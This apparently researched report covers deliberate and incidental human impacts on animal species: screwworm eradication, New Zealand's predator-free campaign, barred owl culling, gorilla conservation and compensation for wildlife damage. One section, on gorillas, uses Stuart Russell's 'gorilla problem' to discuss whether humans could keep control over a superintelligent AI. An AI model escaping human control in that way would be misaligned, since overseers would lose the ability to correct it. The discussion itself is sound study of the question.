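Both methods stop 90% of the breeding in the first generation. The insecticide keeps killing the same share, so the population only halves each generation. The sterile males outnumber the wild ones by 9 to 1 at first, 18 to 1 in the next generation and about 950 to 1 by the fourth. Releasing sterile males therefore becomes more efficient as the pests become rare, unlike most ways of killing them. Real programs need many more flies than the model implies, because factory-bred males compete poorly for mates.

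The United States cleared the Southeast of screwworms by 1959 for about $10 million. It declared the Southwest clear in 1966 after spending $32 million, less than ranchers there had been losing every year. But flies kept crossing from Mexico. Knipling had told Texas ranchers in 1958 that their state would not be free of the fly until Mexico was, according to the National Agricultural Library's *Southwestern Ranchers Press for Action*.

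The United States and Mexico therefore pushed the fly south together, and by 2000 the campaign had reached Panama. The land is narrow there, so a limited number of sterile flies could keep the screwworm from spreading back north. Vargas-Terán, Hofmann and Tweddle, in *Impact of Screwworm Eradication Programmes Using the Sterile Insect Technique*, estimate that the campaign cost about $1.3 billion over 45 years and that livestock producers gain roughly the same amount every year. Hofmann worked for the program, so the estimate is not independent. But even if the true benefit were a tenth as large, the campaign would have repaid its cost in about ten years.

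### The screwworm's return

In 2023 cases surged in Panama, and the fly spread through Central America and Mexico. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance, among other things. Governments had also cut spending, and they had wound down the joint US–Mexican commission that ran the campaign because there seemed to be no screwworms left to fight. Vargas-Terán and some other experts believe that both countries would be better off if the commission were still active, according to the East Foundation's *A U.S. Mexico Partnership Beat Screwworms. Why Are They Back* (2026).

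On June 3, 2026, the USDA confirmed screwworm in a three-week-old calf in Texas. By November 29 it had confirmed 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them in November. The outbreak is still small compared with 1972, when there were 95,000 American cases, according to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*.

But the authorities don't have enough sterile flies. Plants in Panama and Mexico make about 200 million a week, too few for the area the fly now covers, according to Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026). The USDA has moved some releases from Texas to Arizona and New Mexico, and South Texas has since had more cases. A new $600 million plant in Texas should open in April. Until then, the fly's spread depends a lot on the weather. In KJZZ's *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather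 is playing a role* (2026), Arizona's state veterinarian estimates that two or three straight days below about 50°F would kill many of the flies. His deputy expects a "population explosion" if the fly reaches Florida and California this winter.

People targeted the screwworm because of the damage it does. It has almost no emotional appeal, and few people objected to the release of sterile flies.

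### New Zealand's plan to remove introduced predators

New Zealand had no land mammals except bats before people arrived, so many of its birds nest on the ground and have little defense against mammal predators. Rats came on ships. Settlers brought possums from Australia for their fur, and in the 1880s the government released stoats to kill rabbits, although bird experts warned against it. In 2016 the government launched Predator Free 2050, a campaign to remove rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the whole country by 2050.

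Workers use traps and poison, including bait dropped from helicopters. In 2015 James Russell and his colleagues estimated that it would cost about NZ$9 billion over 50 years to clear New Zealand. The country had already removed rats from many islands, including the 113-square-kilometer Campbell Island in 2001. The mainland is much harder, because animals can walk back in from the next valley. Teams in Wellington started with a peninsula, where they had to defend only a narrow strip of land.

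The program changed in 2025 and 2026. The government closed the state company that had funded the large projects and gave its work to the Department of Conservation. In November 2025 the conservation minister, Tama Potaka, added feral cats to the target list, calling them "stone cold killers". Kinship's *New Zealand Feral Cat Cull 2050* reports that over 90% of consultation participants backed better management of feral cats, though better management need not mean eradication. In June 2026 the New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) announced money for the first eradication project in mainland Auckland. The next month, the Otago Daily Times' *Permit system for feral cat trapping to be rolled out* (2026) reported that an online system would make it easier to get permission to trap cats on conservation land.

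Cat welfare groups have had little success opposing this. Alley Cat Rescue (2026), an American charity, reports that nobody replied to a letter it sent from 178 scientists, vets and animal control experts, who thought eradication impossible and preferred sterilization. The government says it will not target pets, but strays that live on food from people are harder to classify. According to ifeng's *举全国之力杀猫* (2026), a Chinese news article, Auckland treats any cat without a microchip or proof of an owner as feral. The article also describes a North Canterbury hunting contest that includes children, where competitors killed 441 cats in 2026.

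These animals became targets because they came from abroad and eat native wildlife. Foreign origin alone isn't enough, since New Zealand also has more than 20 million sheep, which are foreign but useful. Brushtail possums are protected in Australia, where they are native.

### Shooting barred owls to save spotted owls

The barred owl comes from eastern North America and spread west during the twentieth century, probably helped by the trees that settlers planted on the plains. In the old forests of the Pacific coast, it met the northern spotted owl, a smaller relative that the US government listed as threatened in 1990, mainly because of logging. Barred owls eat a wider range of prey than spotted owls, live closer together and drive them off their territories.

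David Wiens and his colleagues tested whether shooting barred owls would help spotted owls. They removed 2,485 barred owls from parts of five study areas and left the rest of each area alone. They reported in 2021 that spotted owls declined by 0.2% a year where they had removed barred owls and by 12.1% a year elsewhere. Protecting the forest was therefore not enough to sustain the spotted owls.

In August 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. Trained shooters would attract the birds with recorded calls. The plan covers less than half of the area where barred owls and spotted owls overlap, and it can't eradicate barred owls because more would keep arriving from places where nobody shoots them. Participation is voluntary, so the number killed will depend on who funds the work.

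Animal welfare groups sued to stop the plan. They estimated it would cost $1.35 billion, based on a grant that worked out at about $3,000 an owl, though supporters expect it to be far cheaper. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution by Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana to overturn the plan. Some timber companies supported the shooting because a further decline in spotted owls could bring tighter limits on logging.

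Barred owls are appealing birds that do people no direct harm, and the government made them a target because they compete with a species it had promised to save. People caused much of the spotted owl's decline, so there is a good argument that they owe it help, but under this plan the barred owls bear most of the harm. Arian Wallach and other supporters of "compassionate conservation" argue that people should not kill healthy wild animals for the sake of a species. The plan could kill many times more barred owls than there are spotted owls alive, so it is very hard to defend unless the survival of a species has value beyond the welfare of individual animals.

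### Why most pests survive

Eradication makes sense under three conditions. People must be able to kill the animals faster than they breed, even when few are left. The area must be closed to new arrivals or have a border short enough to defend. And the harm the animals would do over many years must be large enough to justify the initial cost. Campbell Island met all three conditions, and so did the screwworm program as long as somebody paid for the barrier in Panama. The Canadian province of Alberta has also kept out Norway rats since the 1950s by patrolling a strip of farmland on its eastern border. Mountains and cold, thinly populated land protect most of its other sides.

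Most cities meet none of these conditions. Suppose a city has a million rats and kills 90% of them. If the survivors have plenty of food and triple every few months, there will be 900,000 rats after two triplings. Rats from next door soon move into a cleared building, so the city would have to treat every building at once, and most people would rather just trap the rats in their own. A campaign can also fail after killing almost every animal. In 2021 helicopters spread poison over Gough Island in the South Atlantic, where mice eat albatross chicks, but a few mice survived and the population recovered.

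Rats therefore survive because they breed fast and would cost a lot to remove, and hardly at all because people are kind to them. Even successful campaigns need continued spending. By the early 1960s, most Latin American countries had eliminated the mosquito that spreads yellow fever, but it returned after they relaxed their efforts.

People have sometimes wiped out a pest without trying to. Swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust, possibly trillions of insects, devastated farms on the American plains in the 1870s. By 1902 the species had disappeared, probably because settlers had plowed and grazed the river valleys where it laid its eggs.

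### Should people make a pest extinct on purpose?

Genetic engineering may soon let people wipe out a species worldwide. A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a "gene drive" passes to nearly all of them, so even a harmful trait can spread through a population. Scientists have already bred screwworms whose female larvae die unless they receive an antibiotic. If they linked that trait to a gene drive, each generation would have fewer females until the population collapsed.

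Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, brought together 19 ethicists, scientists and others to discuss three cases:

- **Screwworm.** Most of the group found the argument for extinction compelling. The fly causes painful deaths, infections are hard to treat, and its removal from North and Central America is not known to have done much ecological harm.
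- **Malaria mosquitoes.** Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, so the case might seem stronger. But the parasite that causes malaria can be eliminated without wiping out the mosquitoes that carry it, through vaccines, bed nets, health care and perhaps mosquitoes altered so that they can't carry it.
- **Rats and mice.** The group opposed using gene drives to clear islands if there were more than a negligible risk of wiping out the species worldwide.

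The case against making the screwworm extinct is that a species may have value in itself, whatever it does to others. The fly may also feed some predators and limit the number of deer. Kaebnick and colleagues think these reasons carry limited weight here, but they wonder whether a dislike of parasites influences people's judgment. *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, from the Hastings Center, the bioethics institute where Kaebnick works, adds that economic interest alone would not justify an extinction.

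The group's reasoning about mosquitoes could also apply to the screwworm. Kaebnick and colleagues take the fly's return as a sign that only extinction would solve the problem for good. But if the fly returned partly because of spending cuts and illegal cattle movements, a well-funded barrier might work too, as it did for about two decades. South America would still have the fly. Vargas-Terán and colleagues put its cost there at around $3.5 billion a year, a rough figure that assumes the same cost for every farm animal. The case for extinction therefore rests largely on South America, and Kaebnick and colleagues think that local people should usually have the main say over such releases. They are less sure about this when the aim is extinction, because people elsewhere also have a stake in which species exist.

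Wiping out sparrows also looked like an easy case in 1955. The evidence on screwworms is much better, because large regions have already lived without them for decades. The value of such regional tests is also a good reason to clear South America with sterile flies first, since people could still reverse that by bringing back flies from elsewhere.

People tried to eliminate rats, sparrows and screwworms, which all interfered with human life and had little emotional appeal. Barred owls and New Zealand's cats had more appeal and some human advocates, but people put rarer native species first. Mao spared the sparrows once he accepted that they were useful. People eradicated the screwworm from North America because a cheap method made complete removal possible, but it came back after governments stopped paying enough to keep it out.

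## How gorillas came to depend on human decisions

No government ever ran a campaign against gorillas as governments did against sparrows and wolves. Yet two of the four gorilla subspecies have been declining fast, a third has fewer than 250 animals left, and only the fourth is clearly growing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used gorillas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to explain his worry about superintelligent AI.

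In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He uses "the gorilla problem" to mean the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

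Russell's concern is control. He told Woodson (2020) that no one had come up with even a plausible story of how a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent one forever. He doesn't claim that machines would treat people as people treat gorillas, and he resisted that assumption when the journalist Fortson suggested it in an interview.

### How many gorillas are left

| Subspecies | Where they live | Estimated number | Trend |
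|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | Western Central Africa, from Cameroon to the Congo | 361,900, from surveys in 2003–2013 | Falling by 2.7% a year |
| Grauer's | Eastern Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) | Under 7,000 | Down by about 60% in 20 years |
| Mountain | The Virunga volcanoes, and Bwindi in Uganda | 1,063, from counts in 2015–2018 | Growing |
| Cross River | The border of Nigeria and Cameroon | Under 250 | Unclear, perhaps rising slightly |

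The western lowland estimate comes from *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018), which combined surveys of 59 sites. The estimate was about a third higher than earlier ones, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Massive Study Across Western Equatorial Africa Finds More Gorillas and Chimpanzees*. But in a population that size, a decline of 2.7% a year is a net loss of nearly 10,000 gorillas a year, about nine times the number of mountain gorillas alive. If the decline continued at that rate, about 250,000 would be left now.

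WCS's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* raised the estimate for Grauer's gorillas from 3,800 to 6,800 because surveyors had reached forests they couldn't enter before, not because the population had grown. The figures for Cross River gorillas are the weakest. WAEN's *Cross River Gorilla Population Shows Recovery Signs in New Survey* (2026), from a West African tourism body, reports that surveyors in Nigeria identified 12% more animals than five years earlier, but the increase might only reflect a more thorough search.

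### What killed gorillas, and whether anyone meant to

**Forest clearing** took away gorilla habitat because people wanted the land. Around 1969 Rwanda turned roughly 40% of its mountain gorilla park over to farms growing pyrethrum, a daisy used to make insecticide. Further west, loggers mostly take selected trees, which can leave gorillas plenty to eat because leafy plants grow in the gaps. *Monitoring Great Ape and Elephant Abundance at Large Spatial Scales* gives about 4.1 gorillas per square kilometer (plausible range about 2.3 to 7.4) for Pokola, a logging concession in northern Congo where guards patrolled against poachers. Even the low end is above the average of 1.65 for the surrounding region. This suggests that logging harms gorillas mainly when hunters can follow the new roads.

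**Hunting for meat** is the threat that most often targets gorillas deliberately, because one cartridge can kill a very large animal. Other gorillas die in snares set for antelope. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's *Regional action plan for the conservation of western lowland gorillas* attributes this hunting to demand for wild meat, weak law enforcement, corruption and easier access to remote forest. *Priority Areas for Large Mammal Conservation in Equatorial Guinea* (Murai, Ruffler and colleagues, 2013) notes that in tropical Africa, hunting to supply towns has outweighed hunting for the hunters' own food. Some hunters also kill adult gorillas to sell their young. In this report's terms, hunting gorillas for meat is exploitation, because a hunter who sells the meat would rather there were more gorillas.

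**Mining** harms Grauer's gorillas more indirectly. Eastern DRC has gold, tin and coltan, the ore of a metal used in phones and other electronics. Miners camp deep in the forest, sometimes inside national parks, and eat wild animals, including gorillas, because other meat is scarce there. Most people who buy the phones don't know that the mining harms gorillas.

**War** made all of this harder to stop. Since the 1990s armed groups in eastern DRC have kept rangers out of large areas, spread guns and raised money from the mines. Fighters rarely had an interest in gorillas, but in July 2007 gunmen in Virunga National Park shot several members of one gorilla family and left the bodies uneaten. Investigators suspected that people in the illegal charcoal trade were behind the killings and wanted to intimidate the rangers who protected the gorillas and the forest.

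Ebola has killed huge numbers of western lowland gorillas, with no proven human involvement. Magdalena Bermejo and her colleagues estimated that an outbreak in 2002 and 2003 killed about 5,000 in and around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. Gorillas may still depend on people for protection from the disease. In 2017, Peter Walsh and his colleagues reported promising results from an oral Ebola vaccine in captive chimpanzees, but American laboratories were already retiring their chimpanzees, and the work stopped.

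The record therefore supports Russell's claim that nobody planned the outcome. Hunters meant to kill individual gorillas, but hardly anyone wanted gorillas gone. For most of the twentieth century, what happened to gorillas followed from decisions about farmland, meat and metal, several of which were made without any thought of gorillas. The word "deign" is slightly misleading because it suggests that humans considered the matter and gave permission.

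### The recovery of mountain gorillas

Fewer than 620 mountain gorillas were alive in the 1980s, according to *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), from the German research institute Senckenberg. The Guardian's *Gorillas on the Rise* gives a low point of barely 250, which matches a 1981 count of the Virunga volcanoes alone. Virunga had 480 gorillas in 2010 and 604 at the next census, according to TRT World's *Endangered mountain gorilla population recovers to over 1,000*.

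The gorilla count in Bwindi rose from 400 in 2011 to 459 in 2018. Part of that rise may come from better counting, since The Conversation reports that each sweep missed more than half of the groups and lone animals. Surveyors have now finished another census. A Ugandan official told Xinhua that preliminary data show growth (*Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*, 2026), but the government hasn't yet published a new total.

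Martha Robbins and her colleagues (2011) provide the best evidence of what made the difference, by comparing two sets of Virunga gorillas between 1967 and 2008. Both sets had ordinary protection, such as patrols against poachers. One set was also used to people, so trackers could guard each group every day and vets could free animals from snares and treat their infections. The closely guarded gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, while the others declined by 0.7% a year. Robbins and her colleagues estimated that veterinary care accounted for up to 40% of the difference in growth rates, and better protection from poachers for most of the rest. Nobody assigned the gorillas to the two sets at random, but the difference was large and lasted for decades.

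This protection is dangerous work. More than 200 rangers have died in Virunga National Park, many of them in attacks by armed groups.

Protecting the gorillas also costs a lot of money, much of which comes from tourists. In the late 1970s Rwanda's government considered clearing another large piece of the park for cattle. Two American researchers, Amy Vedder and Bill Weber, helped persuade it that tourism would bring in more money than cattle. A foreign tourist now pays $1,500 in Rwanda, or $800 in Uganda, for a permit to spend an hour with a gorilla group.

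Most of the permit money goes to the national agencies that run the parks, and hotels and tour companies earn more from the same visitors. Rwanda passes 10% of its park tourism revenue to nearby communities. Uganda has given them $10 from each gorilla permit and a fifth of park entrance fees. The geographer Chris Sandbrook found in 2010 that most tourist spending around Bwindi left the area, but the remainder was worth more than the area's other sources of income combined. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* reports that a local mayor recently asked for residents to benefit more.

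Scientific American's *Mountain Gorillas on the Rebound* dates the recovery of Bwindi's gorillas from 1991, when Uganda's government began protecting the forest and sharply reduced logging and hunting. The government also evicted the Batwa, who had lived there by hunting and gathering. In 2021 a court ruled that they were owed redress.

Because gorillas earn money, their protection is partly exploitation, though gentle. The test proposed earlier was whether the spending would continue if the income stopped, and in March 2020 the pandemic stopped tourism. That June a poacher speared Rafiki, a well-known male in Bwindi. The poacher said he had been hunting smaller animals and acted in self-defense. But the patrols continued, partly with foreign donations, and no wave of gorilla killings followed. A closure of several months can't show what would happen if tourists never returned.

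### Why other gorillas haven't had the same help

Mountain gorillas are easier to guard than western lowland gorillas. About a thousand of them live in two areas that together cover roughly 800 square kilometers. Western lowland gorillas range over almost 700,000 square kilometers, according to WCS. Western lowland gorillas live in groups of around ten, so guarding each group every day would take about 25,000 teams. About 80% of the gorillas and chimpanzees in their region live outside protected areas.

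Tara Stoinski, who heads the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, says in National Geographic's *Gorilles des montagnes* that the public loves gorillas partly because they resemble us. The same is true of Grauer's gorillas, which tourists visited in the 1970s, before war made the trip too dangerous. Gorillas' appeal brings in money only where visitors and rangers can go safely. TRT World says mountain gorillas also attract tourists partly because they are rare, an advantage that a more numerous subspecies lacks.

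Foreign donors pay for much of the veterinary care and research. Their support and the governments' commitment could both end. Senckenberg reports that recent gains could quickly reverse without continued protection. In 2018, TRT World reported that the DRC had invited oil companies to drill in Virunga.

### Species that disappear as a side effect

Most threatened species receive far less conservation support than gorillas. In 2025, Benoit Guénard and his colleagues reported that about 14,600 conservation projects funded between 1992 and 2016 had given no support to roughly 94% of threatened species. Most of the money went to mammals and birds.

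Pedro Jaureguiberry and his colleagues (2022) ranked the causes of recent wildlife losses, using 163 studies that had compared causes. The largest was change in how people use land and sea, such as clearing forest for crops. The second largest was direct exploitation, which includes hunting, fishing and logging. In the oceans the order was reversed, with direct exploitation first because of fishing.

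That assessment covers declines as well as extinctions. Kristen Saban and John Wiens (2025) studied 912 species of plants and animals that died out over the past 500 years. Most had lived on islands, where the main cause was species that people introduced, such as rats and goats. On continents, the main cause was habitat loss. These figures also leave out species that vanished before anyone described them.

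People have sometimes exterminated a species on purpose. Tasmania's government paid more than 2,000 bounties on the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. Species are lost much more often to farming, fishing and introduced animals.

The tree snails of the Society Islands in French Polynesia are more typical. In the 1970s officials released a predatory snail there to control another introduced snail that was eating crops. They had no wish to harm the native tree snails, but the predator ate those instead. By 2003 Trevor Coote and Éric Loève could find only five of the 61 native species in the wild. Zoos had rescued several others and have since returned some to the islands.

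Appeal and legal protection don't always prevent this kind of loss. The Yangtze river dolphin was protected by Chinese law and famous in local legend. A 2006 survey found none, and Samuel Turvey and his colleagues concluded that the main cause of its disappearance was probably accidental deaths in fishing gear. Saving it would have meant restricting fishing on a river where millions of people made their living.

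### Two objections to the gorilla problem

Gorillas had no say in the origin of humans, because the two lineages separated without any animal choosing it. But people would be making a superintelligent AI deliberately, as Edoardo Campanella points out in the Taipei Times. They could try to shape its goals or decide not to build it.

This is a strong objection to using gorillas to predict how people would lose control. It is a weaker argument that people couldn't lose control, because they can make something on purpose without intending its effects. The officials in French Polynesia chose to release the predatory snail and then couldn't undo the release. The objection also doesn't change what gorillas show about dependence once it exists. Gorilla mothers typically give birth only about every four years, so gorillas can't recover from heavy losses as rats do, and nothing they do has much effect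 on whether the forest stays standing.

The other objection is that the gap in intelligence doesn't explain when or where gorillas declined. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but gorillas became scarce mostly in the last century or so, after guns, roads and distant markets reached their forests. The gap is also the same for every gorilla, yet mountain gorillas have increased while Grauer's gorillas have fallen by more than half. Some Grauer's populations in the DRC have stayed stable, which Senckenberg credits to long-term protection, including in forests that local communities manage.

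Russell could reply that guns and roads are products of human intelligence, accumulated over generations. That seems right, and it means the gap in intelligence did eventually put humans in charge. But what happened to gorillas after that depended on governments, wars, prices and charities. The objection therefore doesn't refute Russell's claim about control, but it does make gorillas a poor guide to how a stronger party will use its control. This offers limited comfort, because gorillas had no part in creating the institutions that saved some of them and can't defend those institutions now.

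People used gorillas for meat and, in a few places, to attract tourists, and gorillas conflicted with people mainly by living on land that people wanted. People found them very appealing, but most subspecies still declined, largely as a side effect of other human activities. Mountain gorillas recovered because they were few enough to guard individually and because governments earned more from protecting them than from clearing their forest. Foreign advocates paid for much of the rest of their protection, so the gorillas' treatment now mixes care with exploitation.

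## Who pays for living beside elephants, lions and wolves

People who live near gorillas mainly lose the use of the land the gorillas live on. Families who live near elephants and lions can also lose crops, livestock or a relative, while many of the people most eager to protect these animals live far away.

A herd of elephants can eat and trample most of a family's maize in one night. TRT World's *Botswana may put elephants in cross-hairs* quotes a member of parliament as saying that elephants had cut maize yields in Botswana's Chobe district by as much as 72%. He was arguing for a return to hunting, so the figure is probably near the top of the range.

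Losses to predators are often small on average. *Patterns of livestock depredation and Human–wildlife conflict in Misgar valley of Hunza* reports on a survey of 100 households in northern Pakistan. The villagers said that wolves killed 168 of their animals and snow leopards 142 between 2014 and 2019. That is about 51 a year out of 9,273 animals, or roughly one in 180. But a snow leopard that gets into a pen may kill many sheep in a night, and one family then bears most of the valley's loss for the year.

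Elephants also killed 2,853 people in India from 2019 to 2023, by the government's count. In 2021 Sumeet Gulati and his colleagues published a survey of 5,196 households near 11 Indian wildlife reserves. They added up the crops, livestock, injuries and deaths that each household blamed on wild animals, and put a money value on the deaths. Households that had trouble with elephants lost about 600 times as much, on average, as households that had trouble with wild pigs. The ratio depends on the money value assigned to a life and on a small number of deaths. Still, a program that pays only for eaten crops would miss most of the harm elephants do.

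Some costs seldom appear in compensation claims. Farmers guard their ripening crops in the fields at night, which exposes them to malaria and elephants, and some parents keep children home from school to help. *The gendered costs of human–wildlife conflict*, a review of research from many countries, finds that women often have to earn extra wages after a loss and have less access to compensation than men.

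### What one calf is worth

*The unequal burden of human-wildlife conflict* (Braczkowski, O'Bryan and colleagues, 2023) compared how badly losing one calf would hurt cattle keepers in 133 countries. The researchers mapped where cattle live within the range of 18 large carnivores, including lions, wolves and snow leopards, then divided the price of a 250-kilogram calf by the average yearly income per person in each region. Other researchers had estimated those incomes from how brightly each region is lit at night.

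In developing countries the calf was worth 32% of a year's income on average, compared with 4% in developed countries. In eight countries, including Tanzania, Malawi and Cambodia, it was worth more than a year's income. In Sweden, Canada, the United States, Australia and Spain it was worth less than 2%.

These figures, which use data from 2009, measure how much a loss would hurt, but don't show how often predators attack. They also compare the calf with one person's income, although families pool what they earn. For a family of five on average incomes, 32% of one person's income is about 6% of the family's. But many cattle keepers earn less than the average for their region, and some lose several animals a year. Braczkowski and colleagues cite local studies that recorded actual losses of 17% of a person's yearly income in a national park in Bhutan and over 19% beside the Serengeti in Tanzania.

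The poorest areas are also important habitat for the predators. About 78% of the lion's range and 89% of the snow leopard's are in areas where one calf is worth more than a quarter of a year's income. Across all 18 species, 82% of the range is outside protected areas, so most of these animals depend on people who own livestock.

### Ways of sharing the cost

Governments and charities have tried four main ways of moving some of this cost onto other people.

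Compensation funds pay farmers for proven losses to wild animals. A farmer reports a dead cow or a flattened field, an official inspects it, and the fund pays some or all of the value lost. Bulte and Rondeau (2005), in *Why Compensating Wildlife Damages May Be Bad for Conservation*, describe how such funds have failed. Many ran out of money. Farmers who lived far from an office, or could not read, struggled to file claims. A few farmers cheated by planting a field, leaving it untended and claiming for the lost crop at the end of the season.

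Insurance works much the same way, except that herders pay into the fund themselves. Villages in the Indian Himalaya have run small funds like this for livestock killed by snow leopards. Cheating is harder because neighbors usually know whose animal died, and a false claim takes money from them. But unless outsiders add money, insurance only spreads the cost among the herders.

Sweden instead pays for the presence of predators. The indigenous Sami people herd reindeer over huge areas of the north, where wolverines, large relatives of the weasel, live mainly on those reindeer. Since 1996 the state has paid Sami herding communities for each wolverine den or mother with cubs that field staff and herders find, regardless of how many reindeer the wolverines have killed. The rate stayed at 200,000 kronor (roughly €20,000) from 2002 until a recent increase.

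Namibia gives communities a share of the income from wildlife. A 1996 law lets people on communal land form a conservancy, which can sign contracts with safari lodges and hunting companies and keep the money. The government still limits how many animals hunters may kill. More than 80 conservancies now cover about a fifth of the country. In a 2016 study of 77 conservancies, Robin Naidoo and his colleagues found that hunting usually brought in money sooner than tourism and also supplied meat, while tourism mostly provided jobs. They calculated that a ban on trophy hunting would leave many more conservancies unable to cover their costs than the loss of tourism would.

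### How compensation can backfire

Compensating herders in full for livestock killed by predators can remove their reason to protect the animals. Suppose a herder has 50 goats worth $40 each. Without a night guard, lions kill ten a year. A guard costs $150 a year and cuts the loss to two. The table shows the herder's yearly cost under different arrangements.

| | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Goats killed | 10 | 2 |
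| Cost with no payment | $400 | $230 |
| Cost if a fund repays half of each loss | $200 | $190 |
| Cost if a fund repays the full loss | $0 | $150 |
| Cost if a fund pays a fixed $230 for living with lions | $170 | $0 |

With no compensation, the herder saves $170 by hiring the guard. With full compensation, hiring the guard would only lose the herder $150, so the herder doesn't do it. Lions then kill ten goats instead of two, and the fund pays $400 a year instead of $80. Economists call this moral hazard, and it arises because the fund can't see how carefully each herder guards. If the fund repays half of each loss, hiring the guard still saves the herder $10, but the herder bears $190 of the cost. The fixed payment keeps the full $170 saving, because the herder gets the same amount however many goats the lions kill.

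Compensation can also draw more livestock into wild land. Suppose a goat grazing deeper in lion country would earn its owner $6 a year after ordinary expenses, but lions kill one goat in five there even with a guard. The expected loss is $8 a goat, so the owner would lose $2 on each one and keeps the herd away. If a fund repays every loss, the owner earns the full $6 and has reason to add as many goats as the land will feed. The goats eat the grass that antelope need, the antelope decline, and lions turn to the goats.

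Bulte and Rondeau think something like this happened around the Gir forest in India, the last refuge of Asiatic lions. After an insurance scheme began to cover livestock killed by lions, grazing and livestock losses increased and the lions' wild prey declined. They also expect compensation to turn hunters into farmers, who kill fewer animals but clear more of their habitat. Using a mathematical model, Rondeau and Bulte (2007) found in *Wildlife Damage and Agriculture* that compensation could drive the animals extinct and leave local people worse off if people can move into the area freely.

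The guarding problem applies much more widely than the extinction result, which depends on people being free to clear land and settle on it. Where fences, property rights or a park boundary prevent that, compensation may work as intended, and Bulte and Rondeau accept that payments for wolf and bear damage in North America have mostly succeeded. Funds can also make guarding a condition of payment. One in southern Kenya pays for livestock killed by lions only if owners pen their animals at night and keep dogs.

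### What happened after the payments

In a 2014 study of eight years of lion deaths on Maasai land in Kenya, Leela Hazzah and her colleagues estimated that compensation had cut the number of lions people killed by 87–91%. A program called Lion Guardians, which hires young Maasai men to track lions and warn herders, reduced it by 99%, though some of the places it covered also had compensation. Nobody assigned the programs to areas at random, but the drops are too large to dismiss easily.

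Money may change what people do more than how they feel about the animals. In a 2003 study in Wisconsin, Lisa Naughton-Treves and her colleagues found that people whom the state had compensated for wolf attacks were no more tolerant of wolves than people who had reported losses and received nothing.

Sweden has the longest record of payment for presence. Persson, Rauset and Chapron (2015), in *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery*, radio-tracked 95 adult wolverines between 1996 and 2011. The yearly risk of illegal killing was 8% for females, whose litters earn herders money, and 21% for males, which earn them nothing. Females are apparently no harder to kill, since legal hunters in Norway killed both sexes about equally. Persson and colleagues calculated that the population would have shrunk by about 3% a year if females had faced the same risk as males. Instead,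 recorded litters rose from 57 in 2002 to 125 in 2012. Finland, which paid for dead reindeer, had very few litters in its herding area.

The study can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the people who counted the dens. Poachers used to dig out dens and kill mothers with their cubs, but nobody has reported an attempt since 1996. The poachers may have stayed away because the people counting dens might see them.

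The success has not lasted everywhere. Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson (2026), in *The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments*, returned to the northern county of Norrbotten and found that herders had lost trust in the payments. Swedish law says the rate should follow actual costs, but the state left it at 200,000 kronor for two decades and then added only 25,000. The payment's real value has halved, according to *Crisis for Sweden's celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, 2026). Herders told the researchers that they had become "carnivore breeders rather than meat producers". Wolverines have probably declined in the county, though milder winters have also made dens harder to find. The species is still spreading south.

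A program like this gets more expensive as it succeeds, because more wolverines mean more payments and more dead reindeer. A government that budgeted for a rare animal may be unwilling to keep paying once it is common. African versions are newer, and researchers have studied them very little, according to *Milking the lions* (Hamm, Holmes and colleagues, 2025). CERE's *Using incentive payments to promote human–carnivore coexistence* describes a pilot in the Ngorongoro area of Tanzania that pays for lions. Göran Bostedt, who worked on the study, warns that conservation is hard to sustain where local people experience predators as a net loss.

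### Botswana's elephants and their distant defenders

In Griffith University's *Earth's poorest pay highest price for human-wildlife conflict* (2023), Christian Lessmann, who worked with Braczkowski, says that richer countries largely shape the norms for conserving species while poor people mostly bear the burden. The same split exists within countries, as in Colorado, where city voters backed the return of wolves that now live among ranchers.

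Botswana has about 130,000 elephants, more than any other country. President Ian Khama banned trophy hunting in 2014, after surveys found wildlife declining in the north. His successor, Mokgweetsi Masisi, lifted the ban in 2019. When Germany and Britain considered tighter limits on importing trophies in 2024, Masisi offered to send them tens of thousands of elephants. He told the German newspaper Bild that it was "very easy to sit in Berlin and have an opinion". *Ботсвана заплаши Германия да й изпрати 40 хил. слона*, a Bulgarian news article, also reports his complaint that Botswana bears the burden of preserving these animals for the whole world.

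The dispute resumed this autumn. ABC News' *Botswana has so many elephants it approved the killing of 23* (2026) reports that the government licensed hunters to kill 23 elephants to provide meat for rural communities on the 60th anniversary of independence. After protests from abroad, the environment minister, Wynter Mmolotsi, denied that Botswana wanted to eliminate elephants, as Malunga reports in *Mmolotsi Rejects Elephant Elimination Claims*. The hunt also had critics in Botswana, including Khama and the country's Elephant Protection Society. An elder in the tourism town of Maun said his community should have received buffalo instead, according to Addamah (2026), in *Botswana faces criticism over elephant hunts for independence celebrations*.

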